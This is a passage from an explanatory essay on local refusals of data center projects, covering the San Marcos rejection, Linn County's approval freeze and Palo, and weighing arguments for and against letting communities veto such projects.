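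A redesign does not always satisfy opponents. In San Marcos, Texas, a developer failed to win enough council votes for a $1.5 billion data center in August 2025 and returned with stricter limits on water use. The council rejected the revised plan 5–2 in February 2026, after more than 130 public comments. Water was the main issue because the city depends on the Edwards Aquifer and a spring-fed river. The city then changed its development code to restrict the use of drinking water for cooling, according to Carbon Direct. Common Dreams says the city became the first in Texas to ban data centers through zoning.

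### Linn County's freeze

In July 2026, the supervisors of Linn County, Iowa, voted 2–1 to freeze new data center approvals for 18 months. The freeze covers only land outside the county's cities and towns. Sami Scheetz, who voted against it, argued that developers would turn to small municipalities with weaker rules and fewer staff, according to Direct Message News' *Linn County, Iowa just froze all new data center approvals* (2026).

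Palo, a town of fewer than 1,500 people inside the county, seems to fit that argument. Google was exploring a data center near the town, by the closed Duane Arnold nuclear plant, and Palo wrote its own data center ordinance that summer. The freeze doesn't apply within Palo's limits. If the site ends up under the town's control, its council could have to negotiate with Google, one of the world's richest companies, without help from the county's planners.

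However, the freeze does not explain why Google was interested in Palo. The company was already looking at the area around the time of the vote, and a nuclear plant has the high-voltage lines that a data center needs. Scheetz's argument would be stronger if a developer had chosen county land before July and moved to a town afterward, but no such case has been reported so far.

Supporters of the freeze, including Scheetz's Republican challenger, Rex Meyer, wanted time to study how much power and water data centers use. The county already had a data center ordinance, but officials can reasonably pause if projects have outgrown the rules. The pause would work better if the towns agreed to it too. Otherwise, the county may finish its new noise and water rules in early 2028 with the largest campus just outside its jurisdiction.

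Restrictions at every level of government can push projects elsewhere. A statewide moratorium protects small towns from receiving the projects that a county turns away, but developers can still build in another state. New York's pause could therefore slow construction in New York without much reducing the national total.

### The case for letting communities refuse

A community that can refuse a project has something to bargain with. In the opening example, compensating the 500 households within earshot would cost $1.5 million a year. The developer has good reason to offer that sum or buy quieter equipment if the community can say no, but can otherwise save the money. A right of refusal can therefore lead to a better project even when the community never uses it.

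Local opposition also forces developers to disclose information. In Carbon Direct's seven case studies, secrecy was the most consistent complaint, ahead of water or noise. A developer that needs a vote has to answer questions about power, water and the identity of the tenant, while one with by-right approval may not have to.

Mahoney connects the ballot results to an older demand by Black environmental activists for a say in whether polluting facilities come to their neighborhoods, in addition to protection from the pollution. Payments can't meet that demand if officials have already made the decision. Residents may also value a landscape or a river in ways that a compensation formula leaves out, as many people in San Marcos did.

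### The case against a local veto

Most of the people who benefit from a data center live elsewhere, so a local vote excludes them. If the households in the example refused every offer, they would avoid a loss of $1.5 million a year but cost other people $20 million. Uko (2026) reported in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* that President Trump made a cruder version of this argument, saying that communities that oppose data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor." Loudoun County's tax revenue gives the argument some support, but a town that has given up 80 percent of the tax revenue has much less to lose by refusing.

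Refusing a data center can also increase pollution for people who had no vote on it. Based on figures from Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues, moving a data center with an average load of 100 megawatts from the cleanest grid region to the dirtiest would add nearly $12 million a year in local air pollution damage. A move could just as easily reduce pollution, but the community that refuses has no reason to check which will happen.

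The more troubling objection is that some communities are less able to refuse than others. If middle-income towns with lawyers and active civic groups turn projects away, developers may build instead in poorer places, which are nearly absent from Carbon Direct's list of successful campaigns. Refusals that are each reasonable for the town involved could together shift the burden onto poorer people. This is unproven, because nobody has traced where the rejected projects went.

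Taking away the right to refuse would not solve that problem, because it would leave poorer towns with even less leverage. A state could set minimum standards for noise, water, exhaust and disclosure in every jurisdiction, and still let communities refuse even projects that meet them. A developer that left Linn County's farmland for Palo would face the same basic rules there, and Palo's council would not have to write them alone.

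Blocking local projects does least for people who object to AI itself. Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, told Rogelberg that there are now arguments against AI on both the left and the right. Some people at a zoning hearing may care more about jobs or chatbots than about fan noise. A town can block a data center campus, but its residents will use the same AI services as before, probably from a data center in another county. San Francisco's refusals of robotaxi depots did not keep the cars off its streets either.
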